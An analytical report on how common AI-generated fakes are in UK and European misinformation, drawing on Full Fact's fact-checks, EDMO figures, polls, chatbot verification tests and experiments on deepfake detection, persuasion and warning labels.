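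The wording of labels could reduce the problem. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people correctly linked "AI generated" with content made by AI, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them. Another experiment in its review found that labels generally reduced belief in misleading AI images, as intended, but it included no harmless AI images, so it couldn't measure any harm to honest users.

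All of these experiments measure the effect of a warning or label that people have just seen. They don't show whether someone who hears about deepfakes for years becomes steadily more doubtful or gets used to it.

### The YouGov poll

Full Fact's evidence that the British public has been affected comes mainly from a nationally representative poll of UK adults that YouGov carried out for it in late March 2026. Eighty per cent said they were concerned about political misinformation. Only 3% found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated, and only 3% felt very confident about telling genuine political information online from fake. The last two figures measure people's confidence, which can be quite different from their ability to spot fakes.

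Full Fact also reports that, among the concerned 80%, 48% said political misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year, 42% said it had affected their confidence that elections are free and fair, and 27% said it had affected their likelihood of voting. Some press coverage omitted that these figures apply only to the concerned group. Gulf Today, for example, gave the 48% as a share of the whole public. If the concerned group is 80% of adults, the three figures come to about 38%, 34% and 22% of all adults.

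The figures measure what people think has affected them. Even the smaller ones would be alarming if they measured real effects. A person who trusts Parliament less than they did a year ago may have been influenced by misinformation, a genuine scandal, a long wait for an operation or a disappointing government. People can't know how they would have felt without the misinformation, and it is easy to agree with a possible cause when the question names only that one.

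Causation could also run the other way, because someone who already distrusts politicians may see more of what they say as misinformation and so be more concerned about it. The word "affected" is also vague. Full Fact treats the answers as signs of damage, but some worried people may have been affected by becoming more determined to vote.

Above all, these questions covered political misinformation in general. A misleading bar chart or a minister's false statistic would count, so the answers can't show how much of the effect people would blame on AI. To measure how AI fakes affect trust, researchers could follow the same people over time, record what they see, and compare changes in trust between those who see many AI fakes and those who see few. An experiment that varied exposure at random would be better.

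The poll is more useful for showing how little trust there is to lose. Eighty-eight per cent of respondents distrusted social media platforms to provide accurate information, and 86% distrusted political parties. Government department websites were the only source that more people trusted than distrusted. Twenty per cent trusted AI tools, more than twice the 9% who trusted political parties.

### Asking a chatbot whether something is real

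People who no longer trust what they see may ask a chatbot instead. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults surveyed by the consumer group Which? in September 2025 used AI to search the web. A wrong answer can make a fake look genuine or a genuine video look fake, and answers that change from day to day may just add to the confusion.

Full Fact began testing this routinely in February 2026 and published its results in August. Just before publishing a check, reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They asked again afterwards to see whether the answers had improved.

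In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One entry can cover the same mistake by up to four models. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

In 14 of the 33 earlier entries, at least one model labelled a fake or edited image or video as real. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model, for instance, made this mistake with an AI picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight that a passenger had nearly been sucked out of. Only one entry involved the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after Full Fact had published its check.

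So the test is better evidence that chatbots endorse fakes than that they discredit real footage. However, the questions came from claims Full Fact was checking, many of which were about fakes, so the models had fewer chances to reject something genuine. Rejecting genuine footage can matter a great deal, as when Grok wrongly dismissed the Metropolitan Police's video of a Unite the Kingdom protest.

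Chatbots' answers often improved after Full Fact published a check. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave correct answers afterwards, and in other cases Grok and Gemini cited Full Fact's articles. This suggests that chatbots are least reliable in the first hours after an event, before any fact-checker has published, which is also when people most need help.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI said the test didn't reproduce the normal ChatGPT experience and relied on links to social media posts rather than the image or video files. These are fair points about how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were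 already online, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini would have done before they were published.

Google Lens had similar problems a year earlier. A Full Fact investigation, published in The Independent's *Fact check*, found that the tool's AI summaries failed to identify some images as inauthentic. According to Gulf Today, the charity also found that identical searches produced AI summaries that contradicted each other.

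Full Fact's benchmark, a regular test of several leading chatbots, covers a different kind of question. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on the benchmark, describes how fact-checkers and data scientists asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on accuracy, consistency, how up to date they were, openness about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

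Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer. An outdated answer about asylum support could mislead someone badly, but it isn't evidence that the model would misjudge a video.

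Chatbots have done better in other tests. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia when the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested them. The chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass the stories on uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

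There is also experimental evidence that chatbots can inform people. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. AISI reports that people's knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount either way, even when researchers had told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

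These results don't really conflict with Full Fact's. A well-documented political issue has thousands of pages about it, while a picture posted an hour ago may have none. Chatbots seem fairly good at summarising what others have established, but much less dependable when nobody has established the facts yet.

### When doubt is sensible

More doubt isn't necessarily harmful, since some of the lost trust may have been misplaced. If realistic fakes have become more common, people should be less willing to believe a shocking video from a stranger. Someone who hesitates before buying an investment that Keir Starmer seems to recommend is better off for it.

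That depends on whether people doubt the right things. Suppose someone watches 100 clips, of which 10 are fake. If they believe everything, they are right about 90. If they become cynical and reject 30% at random, they reject three fakes and 27 genuine clips, and are right about only 66. A careful viewer who rejects eight of the fakes and five genuine clips is right about 93. Random doubt lowers accuracy here because most of the clips are genuine. If half were fake, it would make no difference to accuracy.

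The experiments on warnings suggest that at least some of the extra doubt is random, since people doubted real videos as well as fake ones. But the harm each mistake does also matters, because believing one fake doctor could lead to a death, while wrongly rejecting a genuine clip of a sleeping seal does no harm.

The other objection is that trust was falling before most people had used generative AI. Chesney and Citron wrote in 2019 that distrust of traditional news had been mounting for years and that Donald Trump and sympathetic broadcasters had stoked it. AI can't have started that decline, and a further decline now may have the same causes.

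They reply that the liar's dividend builds on existing distrust. A voter who trusts neither the politician nor the newspaper has little reason to believe its written account, but a recording could still settle the matter. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues support this, since claims of fakery worked against text and mostly failed against video. If AI makes people stop trusting video too, they will lose a kind of evidence that survived the earlier decline in trust. This is a good reason to worry, but nobody seems to have shown that it has happened.

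### Making genuine evidence easier to trust

Those who hold this view tend to care more about helping people confirm what is real than about removing every fake. One approach is to use the provenance standards that Full Fact has called for. Chesney and Citron also foresaw public figures paying a company to record their whole lives so that they could always disprove a deepfake. They warned that this would be terrible for the privacy of the customers and everyone they met.

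A simpler remedy after an emergency is for the authorities to say what they know. After the Liverpool parade crash in May 2025, Merseyside Police published the suspect's nationality and ethnicity earlier than it might have in the past, and Full Fact cited this as a sign that prompt communication can work, Gulf Today reported. There were no riots like those after Southport. The two events differed in many other ways, so the early announcement may not be the reason. But it gave people reliable information about the suspect without their having to judge which videos were real.

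## Does the share of fact-checks show how common AI fakes are?

How much harm AI fakes do, and how much they damage trust, depends partly on how many of them people see. The share of Full Fact's fact-checks that involve AI fakes, nearly a quarter, can't show this by itself, because its editors choose what to check. Full Fact warned in June 2026 that its AI cases "do not necessarily reflect the prevalence of AI-generated content".

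The figure is a better measure of Full Fact's workload than of how common AI fakes are. Full Fact points out that even a fairly low volume of AI content can take a lot of effort to verify during an election, when the team is already busy. If nearly a quarter of a small newsroom's checks deal with AI fakes, that is a real burden on its staff, however common or rare the fakes are in people's feeds.

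### How 5% can turn into a quarter

Suppose 1,000 false posts are going around, and 50 of them (5%) are AI fakes. If fact-checkers cover 12% of the AI fakes and 2% of the other posts, they publish six checks on AI fakes and 19 on the rest, so AI fakes make up 24% of their fact-checks.

Now suppose 400 of the 1,000 posts are AI fakes, but the fact-checkers fail to recognise many of them. They fact-check 2% of the AI fakes and 4% of the other posts, which gives eight fact-checks on AI fakes and 24 on the rest. AI fakes make up 25% of the fact-checks, almost the same share as before, although they are eight times as common among the posts.

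In both cases, the ratio of AI checks to other checks equals the ratio of AI fakes to other false posts, multiplied by how many times more likely an AI fake is to be checked. In the first case, that is 50/950 × 6 = 6/19, or about 0.32. Estimating how common AI fakes are from Full Fact's figure requires this multiplier, which nobody seems to have measured. It may well be above one, since Full Fact's editors favour claims that go viral or relate to breaking news, and AI videos often do both.

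Even an accurate figure would only be AI's share of false posts, and most of what people see online isn't false. If two posts in every 100 on someone's feed were false and a quarter of those involved AI, they would see one AI fake in every 200 posts.

### Flags, glitches and repeated videos

The multiplier depends on Meta's users as well as on Full Fact's choices, because some of the posts Meta passes to its partners are ones that users have flagged. Users who have heard a lot about deepfakes will probably flag more videos, so the number of flagged AI fakes could rise even if the number of fakes didn't. Users can't flag a misleading bar chart on a paper leaflet this way.

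Fact-checkers also have to recognise an AI fake before they can count it. Several of Full Fact's recent checks relied on visual glitches. As AI tools make fewer mistakes, fact-checkers may miss more fakes, and the AI share could fall while the number of fakes rises. If a newsroom started using a deepfake detection tool, like the one the Electoral Commission tried out for the May 2026 elections, it might find more fakes, and the share could rise even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

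Written falsehoods are the hardest to classify. If someone asks a chatbot to write a false article about asylum seekers, the text has no misshapen flag or odd sound to show that AI wrote it, so a fact-checker would probably treat it as an ordinary false claim. Full Fact's figure is therefore likely to be mainly a count of images, video and audio.

The share also depends on whether versions of the same video count separately. Full Fact recently checked a video in which Bill Gates seems to say that water shortages will kill one billion people by 2027, as well as the similar Elon Musk video with the date 2030. These could count as two AI fakes or as two versions of one hoax. If a team publishes 100 checks, 24 of them on AI fakes, and ten of those 24 are on versions of the same video, counting the ten as one lowers the AI share from 24% to 16% (15 of 91).

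Merging only the AI checks would be unfair, though, because older kinds of misinformation repeat as well. Full Fact calls false claims that keep coming back "zombie" claims, and the confusion over NHS waiting lists is one of them. Merging repeats of both kinds might leave the AI share much as it is.

A count of articles also doesn't measure audience size. In May 2026 Full Fact checked claims that a newly elected Reform UK councillor did not exist, and one post making the claim had more than 380,000 views on X. That check counts the same as one on a fake that a few hundred people saw. The number of readers also varies between checks. Full Fact reported that its most-read check of 2025, on Labour's claim that Reform UK would "scrap the NHS", had 104,450 readers. None of the five most-read checks that year mentioned AI in the headline, though one was about an invented rule on cash withdrawals,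 a subject on which AI videos were common.

The share also depends on how much else the team checks. Partway through the 2024 general election campaign, Full Fact's editor told the trade magazine Press Gazette that the team had published verdicts on more than 120 claims or repeats of claims and had checked seven television debates and interviews live. By the end of the campaign, it had published about 217 verdicts. With so many politicians' claims to check, AI fakes would have been a small share of the work even if there had been quite a few of them.

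The staff cuts after Google withdrew its funding could instead have raised AI's share. If Full Fact published 640 checks a year and 160 were on AI fakes, AI's share would be 25%. If it then dropped 100 of the other checks and kept all 160 on AI fakes, the share would rise to about 30%.

### Full Fact's monthly counts

The charity has also published AI counts for two single months: four suspected cases in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025.

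Dividing the second count by Full Fact's monthly output in 2025 would give a misleading percentage. Full Fact published an average of about 63 fact checks and related pieces a month that year, and 27 is 43% of that. Counting only the 643 fact checks gives an average of about 54 a month and an AI share of 50%. Either percentage would make it look as if AI's share had roughly halved by October 2026.

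That conclusion would be a mistake, because the calculation divides one month's count by a yearly average, and the team may have published far more fact checks than usual that October. If it published 108, the 27 would be a quarter of them. But 108 is twice the monthly average, so the share that month was probably above a quarter, though perhaps well below 43%.

October 2025 also fell in the middle of the wave of videos about invented government rules. If AI's share over a whole year was 24% and Full Fact published as much as in 2025, it would have checked about 13 AI fakes a month (if the total covers only fact checks) or 15 (if it covers everything). Both are about half the 27 it checked in October 2025. The October 2026 figure may cover a longer period that includes quieter months.

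The rise from four to 27 is almost sevenfold, but it's based on only two months, either of which could have been unusual. Monthly counts for the whole period would show much more clearly whether there was a trend.

### What other European fact-checkers counted

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body that monitors disinformation, has figures covering a longer period. Each month it asks the organisations in its fact-checking network how many articles they published and how many of those dealt with AI, then adds up the answers. Full Fact does not appear among the contributors, so the results are a useful comparison.

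In October 2025, AI featured in 12% of the network's checks. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) predicted that the share would keep rising, and for a few months it did. It reached new records of 16% in December, according to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), and 20% in January, according to its *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026).

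The share has since been lower. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) puts it at 15% in September, the same as in June, after a fall in August.

| Month | Organisations replying | Fact-checking articles | Articles involving AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 32 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 38 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 34 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
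| September 2026 | 35 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

Most of the rise up to January came from checks on AI fakes, which increased from 210 to 325. But the network also published fewer checks on everything else, 1,308 compared with 1,512 in October. If the number of other checks had stayed at 1,512, January's AI share would have been about 18% instead of 20%. The later fall came almost entirely from fewer checks on AI fakes, since the number of other checks was almost the same in September (1,290) as in January.

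The total number of fact-checks can change a lot from month to month. The network published 1,486 in November, according to EDMO's *Rapport mensuel n° 54* (2025), and 1,253 in February, according to EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026). If February had had as many AI checks as January, they would have made up 26% of February's total. Different organisations also reply in different months, which could move the share by a point or two even if what people post didn't change.

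January's high figure seems to have had a lot to do with the news. The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, there were mass protests in Iran, and immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis. People wanted to see these events, and AI could supply scenes that nobody had filmed. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita found a network of TikTok accounts that made money from AI videos of protests, including some about Iran and Venezuela. Other AI videos showed a train accident in Spain and heavy snow in the Russian region of Kamchatka.

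In August, by contrast, the biggest subject was a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. Immigration accounted for about 22% of the network's checks that month, and AI's share fell. The crisis may not have caused that fall, but a link would make sense if many of the claims about Ceuta were rumours, old footage or invented announcements, which don't need AI.

January may not have been the peak. War broke out again between Iran and the US and Israel, and the headline of the March 2026 report, as listed by EDMO's Baltic hub, BECID, describes the false claims about it as one of the largest disinformation phenomena ever detected in the EU. AI fakes had also been prominent in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when EDMO said AI-generated content was leading the false news for the first time.

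However, AI can't have featured in more than about 12% of the network's checks in June 2025, because October's 12% was a record. A kind of content can apparently dominate the most prominent stories while making up a small part of the total. In October, three of the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU were AI fakes: scenes of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the theft at the Louvre, and a picture of Ukraine's President Zelensky in platform shoes. In September 2026, one of the top five was entirely AI-generated and another was partly AI-generated.

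EDMO bases these rankings on fact-checkers' reports from different countries and not on views, so they may not mean that AI fakes reach more people than their share of checks suggests. A fake picture of a hurricane needs no translation, so it can easily turn up in many countries, while a false claim about one country's pensions usually stays in that country. If fact-checkers in several countries write about the same fake, it can also add several articles to the network's AI total.

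### Why Full Fact's share is higher

Full Fact's share of nearly a quarter is well above the network's 15% in September 2026. Different dates probably don't explain the whole gap. Both counted their AI checks for October 2025, when the network's share was 12% and Full Fact had 27. For those 27 to be 12% of its output, Full Fact would have had to publish about 225 fact checks that month, more than four times its monthly average.

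One likely reason is the wave of videos about invented British government rules. A hoax about a British curfew has little appeal in Portugal or Estonia, so these videos would add many checks to Full Fact's total but few to EDMO's.

Language may also matter, because videos in English can reach a huge audience. EDMO has noted that false claims from the UK spread easily across Europe because they are in English. People who make AI videos for money therefore have a good reason to use English even if they live in another country, as many of the makers of anti-immigration videos that the BBC traced did.

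The two figures may also cover different things. EDMO counts false content created or manipulated with AI. Full Fact's share would be higher if it also includes wrong answers by chatbots. Full Fact's "everything" could also leave out explainers and other articles that EDMO's members include in their totals.

The network's figure is also an average over more than 30 organisations. Some concentrate on politicians' speeches and others on viral posts, so their individual shares must range from well below 15% to well above it. Full Fact's figure might not be unusual compared with those of members that do similar work.

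Both sources show a steep rise in AI fakes during 2025, and this agreement is more informative than the gap between them. The rise was reported by dozens of organisations, in different countries and with different funders. A change in Full Fact's own habits could reasonably explain a rise that only it reported, but it is much harder to believe that so many newsrooms changed their habits in the same way at the same time unless there were more AI fakes to check. However, the European figures for 2026 don't support the idea that the share keeps growing.

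### Evidence from X's Community Notes

Community Notes on X provides the largest set of evidence that doesn't depend on what professional fact-checkers choose to check. Drolsbach and Pröllochs's *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), which Simon and Altay cite, covers 91,452 flagged posts, about 140 times the number of fact checks Full Fact published in 2025.

The dataset's size makes it good for comparing AI fakes with other false posts, but it is less useful for estimating how common either kind is, because the users who write notes also choose which posts to correct. They may enjoy exposing a clever fake, or ignore one so obvious that a correction seems pointless. They also have to recognise AI content, which is typically very hard for both people and software, according to the research that Drolsbach and Pröllochs review.

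These users choose quite different posts to check than professionals do. When Alexios Mantzarlis looked at posts on X that AFP had fact-checked, only about one in five had a corrective note. With so little overlap, both groups are probably missing many false posts, so neither group's share of AI fakes is a reliable guide to the share among all false posts on the platform.

An earlier study, *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024), used the same kind of evidence to track change over time. It relied on users' notes to identify AI-made images and videos from December 2022 to September 2023. The number identified rose over the period, with a first spike in March 2023, just after the release of a new version of the image generator Midjourney. Most of the material wasn't political.

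The timing of the spike suggests that a new tool can cause a sudden jump in AI content. The tool could also have made people more alert. Many people were talking about AI images in March 2023, and some of the extra notes may have come from users who had just learned to look for them.

### Fact-checked images

Researchers from Google and several fact-checking organisations measured the rise of AI over a longer period, among images that fact-checkers had written about. 404 Media covered the study in 2024 under the headline *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector*. That headline is too strong, because a study of images can't show how AI compares with false articles, misleading statistics or politicians' speeches. The images also came from fact-checks, so the study helps trace when AI images became common in fact-checkers' work but has the same selection problem as Full Fact's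 figure.

404 Media argued that this problem made the study's results too low. Generating a fake image takes much less effort than checking one, so fact-checkers would fall further behind as the number of AI images grew. This is a good argument about the number of AI fakes, because a team already working at full capacity can't do more checks, however many fakes there are.

That argument is weaker when applied to AI's share of fact-checks. A false caption on an old photograph also takes seconds to write and much longer to check, so fact-checkers miss plenty of those too. AI's share of checks would be too low only if fact-checkers miss a larger proportion of AI fakes than of other false claims. They might, if AI fakes are harder to recognise or if fact-checkers skip the repetitive ones. But they might miss a smaller proportion if AI fakes are more eye-catching.

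### Polls and test accounts

Polls don't depend on what fact-checkers choose to check. In the Demos poll, almost one in three UK adults recalled seeing political deepfakes. That gives some idea of how many people AI fakes reach, but not of how many fakes each person sees, because someone who saw one deepfake would give the same answer as someone who saw 50. People also can't report fakes they took for real, and some of those they noticed may not have been fake.

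The BBC's accounts for invented voters came closer to measuring prevalence, because journalists could see what the platforms showed the accounts. But a few invented people can't represent the whole electorate, and AI video has improved so much since the 2024 election that the result is a poor guide to 2026. Repeating the exercise now with more accounts would be a cheap way to get a rough answer.

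### How to measure prevalence properly

A reliable answer would need a random sample of what people see. Platforms record which posts appear on whose screens, so they could draw a sample of views by adults in the UK and give it to independent researchers. The sample should be of views rather than posts, because a sample of posts would give a video with ten viewers the same weight as one with ten million.

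The sample would have to be large, because AI fakes may be rare compared with holiday photographs and football clips. If one view in 200 were of an AI fake, a sample of 1,000 views would contain about five, and chance could easily make that two or nine. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 50, enough to put the true share between roughly 0.36% and 0.64%.

Researchers would also need a fixed definition of an AI fake. For each item, they should record separately whether someone used AI to make or alter it and whether it is false or misleading. An advert can include an AI-generated sunset without being a fake, and an old video of Dubai airport with a caption about Riyadh is false even though no one used AI. With both answers, researchers could calculate AI's share of misinformation and the share of everything people see that is AI fakes. They would have to decide in advance how to classify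 borderline cases, such as the Hannah Arendt lecture, and use the same rules each time they repeated the study.

They would still make mistakes in spotting AI, and when AI content is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sampled posts involve AI. The researchers spot 80% of these, or 160, but also wrongly label 1% of the other 9,800 posts as AI, which adds 98. They would report 258 AI posts, and more than a third of those would be errors.

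Researchers can correct for this by being tested on posts whose origin is already known. In this example, they would catch 80% of the AI posts in the test and wrongly label 1% of the others as AI. They would then subtract the 1% from the 2.58% they had reported and divide the result by 0.79, the difference between the two rates, to get the true share of 2%. The correction works only if the test posts are about as hard to judge as the posts being studied, so the researchers would have to keep adding examples from the newest AI tools.

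The main obstacle is access to the data. Full Fact wants the government to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to give independent researchers, including accredited fact-checkers, secure and timely access to platform data. If platforms refused to co-operate, researchers could pay a representative group of people to share what appears on their screens. That would be slower and raise privacy problems, and the people who agreed might not be typical.

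Full Fact could improve its figure without help from the platforms. It could publish the number of AI checks and the total for each month, along with its rule for what counts as an AI check. It could also record every claim that staff bring to the morning meeting, including those the editor turns down. If AI fakes made up 10% of those claims and 24% of the published checks, the charity would know how much its editor's choices were raising the figure, but not how many fakes its staff had scrolled past without noticing.

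## Do AI fakes change what people believe and do?

Even an exact count of AI fakes would not show how much harm they do, because most people who see one probably carry on as before. A fake usually does harm only when someone sees it, believes it is real, changes their mind about something and then acts, and people drop out at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video gets a million views. If 40% of viewers think it is real, 10% of those change their minds and 1% of those act, 400 people act differently. That would be a major fraud if all 400 put their savings into a fake investment, but 400 changed votes spread across the country would almost certainly not affect the result of a general election.

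The first number in that sum is unreliable. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, looked for ways to estimate the effects of Russian influence operations on the UK and concluded that there is no adequate method. It called the reach and engagement figures in most reporting "highly limited and likely misleading". One problem is that nobody knows how much of the counted activity comes from bots. The 8.4 million views of the fake curfew videos are a figure of this kind, so they may include bots too.

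### Can people recognise AI fakes?

People are slightly better than chance at telling AI videos from real ones. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips each in November 2025. Half were real, and the rest came from the then-recent video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

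That average combines very different results for different tools. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall figure, 60%, from 87 people. But their participants recognised 79% of the clips made by animating a still picture and only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written description. There were only six clips of each kind, so one or two very convincing ones could account for much of the gap.

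*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test, and the most relevant to emergencies. It used nine AI generators to continue real footage of wars, disasters and other crises from the first frame. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as AI, but 52.9% of those from commercial ones. For two of the commercial tools, Kling and Seedance 2.0, they recognised 45.1% and 40.7%. The reviewers also mistook about 28% of the real clips for AI, so they could tell even Seedance 2.0's clips from real ones slightly better than chance, but not well enough to be much use.

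Software may not help people spot the fakes. All five reviewers took 633 of the generated clips for real, and Google's Gemini was right about 55% of the time when it had to tell those clips from real ones. Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to videos as people share them on social media. Detectors built for AI video caught 46% of the fakes before this simulation and 1.4% afterwards.

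AI-generated voices are about as hard to detect as AI-generated video. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked only whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

It is less clear that still images from newer tools are harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on fake legal evidence, cites an experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people were substantially worse at recognising images from more advanced models. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025, and found that the newer ones were not necessarily harder. Each generator has its own faults. Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example,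 often makes skin too smooth. Teaching people what to look for helped, and there was no significant decline among the 342 who took another test five months later. But the lessons covered the faults of particular tools, and the makers will presumably fix those faults.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies, which found that people's ability to detect deepfakes is inconsistent and often too poor to rely on. People could do worse in real life, because participants were looking for AI and people scrolling through a feed mostly aren't. They could also do better, because the test clips usually came without an account name, a caption or comments, any of which might reveal a fake.

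### Confidence and sharing

In the YouGov poll, UK adults were modest about their ability to spot AI video, which seems about right. Before the test, Xue and colleagues' participants expected to get 62% of the answers right, and they scored almost exactly that. But they overestimated how they compared with other people, ranking themselves on average about 13 places too high out of 100.

Overconfidence about individual clips seems to matter more. People who were surer of their answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the videos and more inclined to think that humans had made them. Those who rated their own AI literacy highly tended to be more overconfident. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, since some people may just be bolder about everything. Participants also only rated how likely they would be to send each clip to family or friends, and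 the average answer was 2.4 on a scale from one to seven.

### Are deepfakes more persuasive than text?

Someone who believes a fake video is real may be no more misled than if they had read the same claim in a false headline. To find out whether the video misleads people more, researchers have to show different people the same lie in different forms.

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, did this with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. They put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for the Democratic presidential nomination, into an imitation Facebook feed. The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people like Warren less,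 but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the other versions or an ordinary attack advert.

Later experiments have had more mixed results. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year student to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with tools anyone can find online, then tested them on 443 people. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6% of participants who read a fake story falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for an audio or video deepfake and 25% for one made with a paid service. Despite these differences, Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, and stories about one of the two politicians had no effect on voting intentions.

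Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a much clearer difference among 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged a politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text alone did not. This is the best evidence against Barari and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Dan's politician was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of them, whereas many Americans had already made up their minds about Warren. If that is the explanation, deepfakes should be most dangerous to people the public barely knows, such as council candidates and head teachers.

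Dan also found that it made no difference whether the video was a deepfake or made with ordinary editing. That fits an Austrian experiment by Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*. In spring 2023 they showed 802 people a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president. Some saw the genuine clip. Others saw one of three versions supporting a false claim that she favoured Christian refugees: the genuine clip with a misleading caption, the clip with audio spliced in from other interviews, or a deepfake.

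The deepfake raised belief in the false claim by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the genuine clip, and the spliced version raised it by 0.44. The difference between the two could easily be chance. Even after the deepfake, the average answer was 4.0 on a seven-point scale, the undecided midpoint. The experimenters also asked about three related false claims, such as whether refugees from Christian countries get special benefits under EU rules, and none of the videos changed belief in those.

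Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed the research up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant studies, only six of which compared deepfakes with another format. The results were inconclusive, and many of the experiments were poorly designed. Later studies suggest that video can probably be more persuasive than text, at least when it is about unfamiliar people, but that AI video has no clear advantage over a competent edit.

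This supports the sceptics less than it might seem to, because even if a deepfake is no more persuasive than an edit, it can show things that splicing can't, such as the House of Commons full of men imposing Sharia law.

### Damage from fakes that people don't believe

Viewers can reject a fake and still think less of the person in it. Participants in Weikmann and colleagues' study found the deepfake the least credible of the four videos. Yet it was the only one that significantly lowered their opinion of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the genuine clip, by 0.30 standard deviations.

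*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In 2021 some of the Americans watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, seemed to give an anti-immigrant speech. People in both countries found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of the politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' own supporters.

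This result is hard to interpret, because a Pelosi supporter who felt worse about her might have half-believed the video or might just have felt worse about everything they were shown. The effect was also narrow and short-lived, since nobody started supporting the Capitol riot and the bad feeling had largely gone by the end of the week.

The same experiment was also a small test of the cumulative effects that the harm-risk model allows for. Seeing the fake twice damaged Pelosi's reputation more than seeing it once, but did not make the claim more believable. This is only a hint that repetition matters, because two viewings in a week are very different from years of videos on the same theme.

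More outrageous deepfakes seem to be less believable but more damaging to the person shown. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Some 89% recognised a fake in which Donald Trump announced a resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made a mild point about an opponent's tax plan. Lucas argued from this that a more scandalous deepfake is less credible and so less able to cause a scandal. But *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an experiment with 1,187 people in the US and the Netherlands, found that implausible deepfakes did more harm to the politician's standing even though fewer people believed them. If that finding is right, counting the people a fake deceives will underestimate the damage it does to the person shown.

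### Warning people that a video is fake

Labels and fact-checks rest on the assumption that people will ignore a video once they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first two, Americans watched a fictional local official appear to confess to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer appear to confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake.

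The table gives the share of people in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty because of what they saw in the video.

| What participants saw | Official (2023) | Influencer (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, with a warning that this video was fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
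| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real video, with a false warning that it was fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
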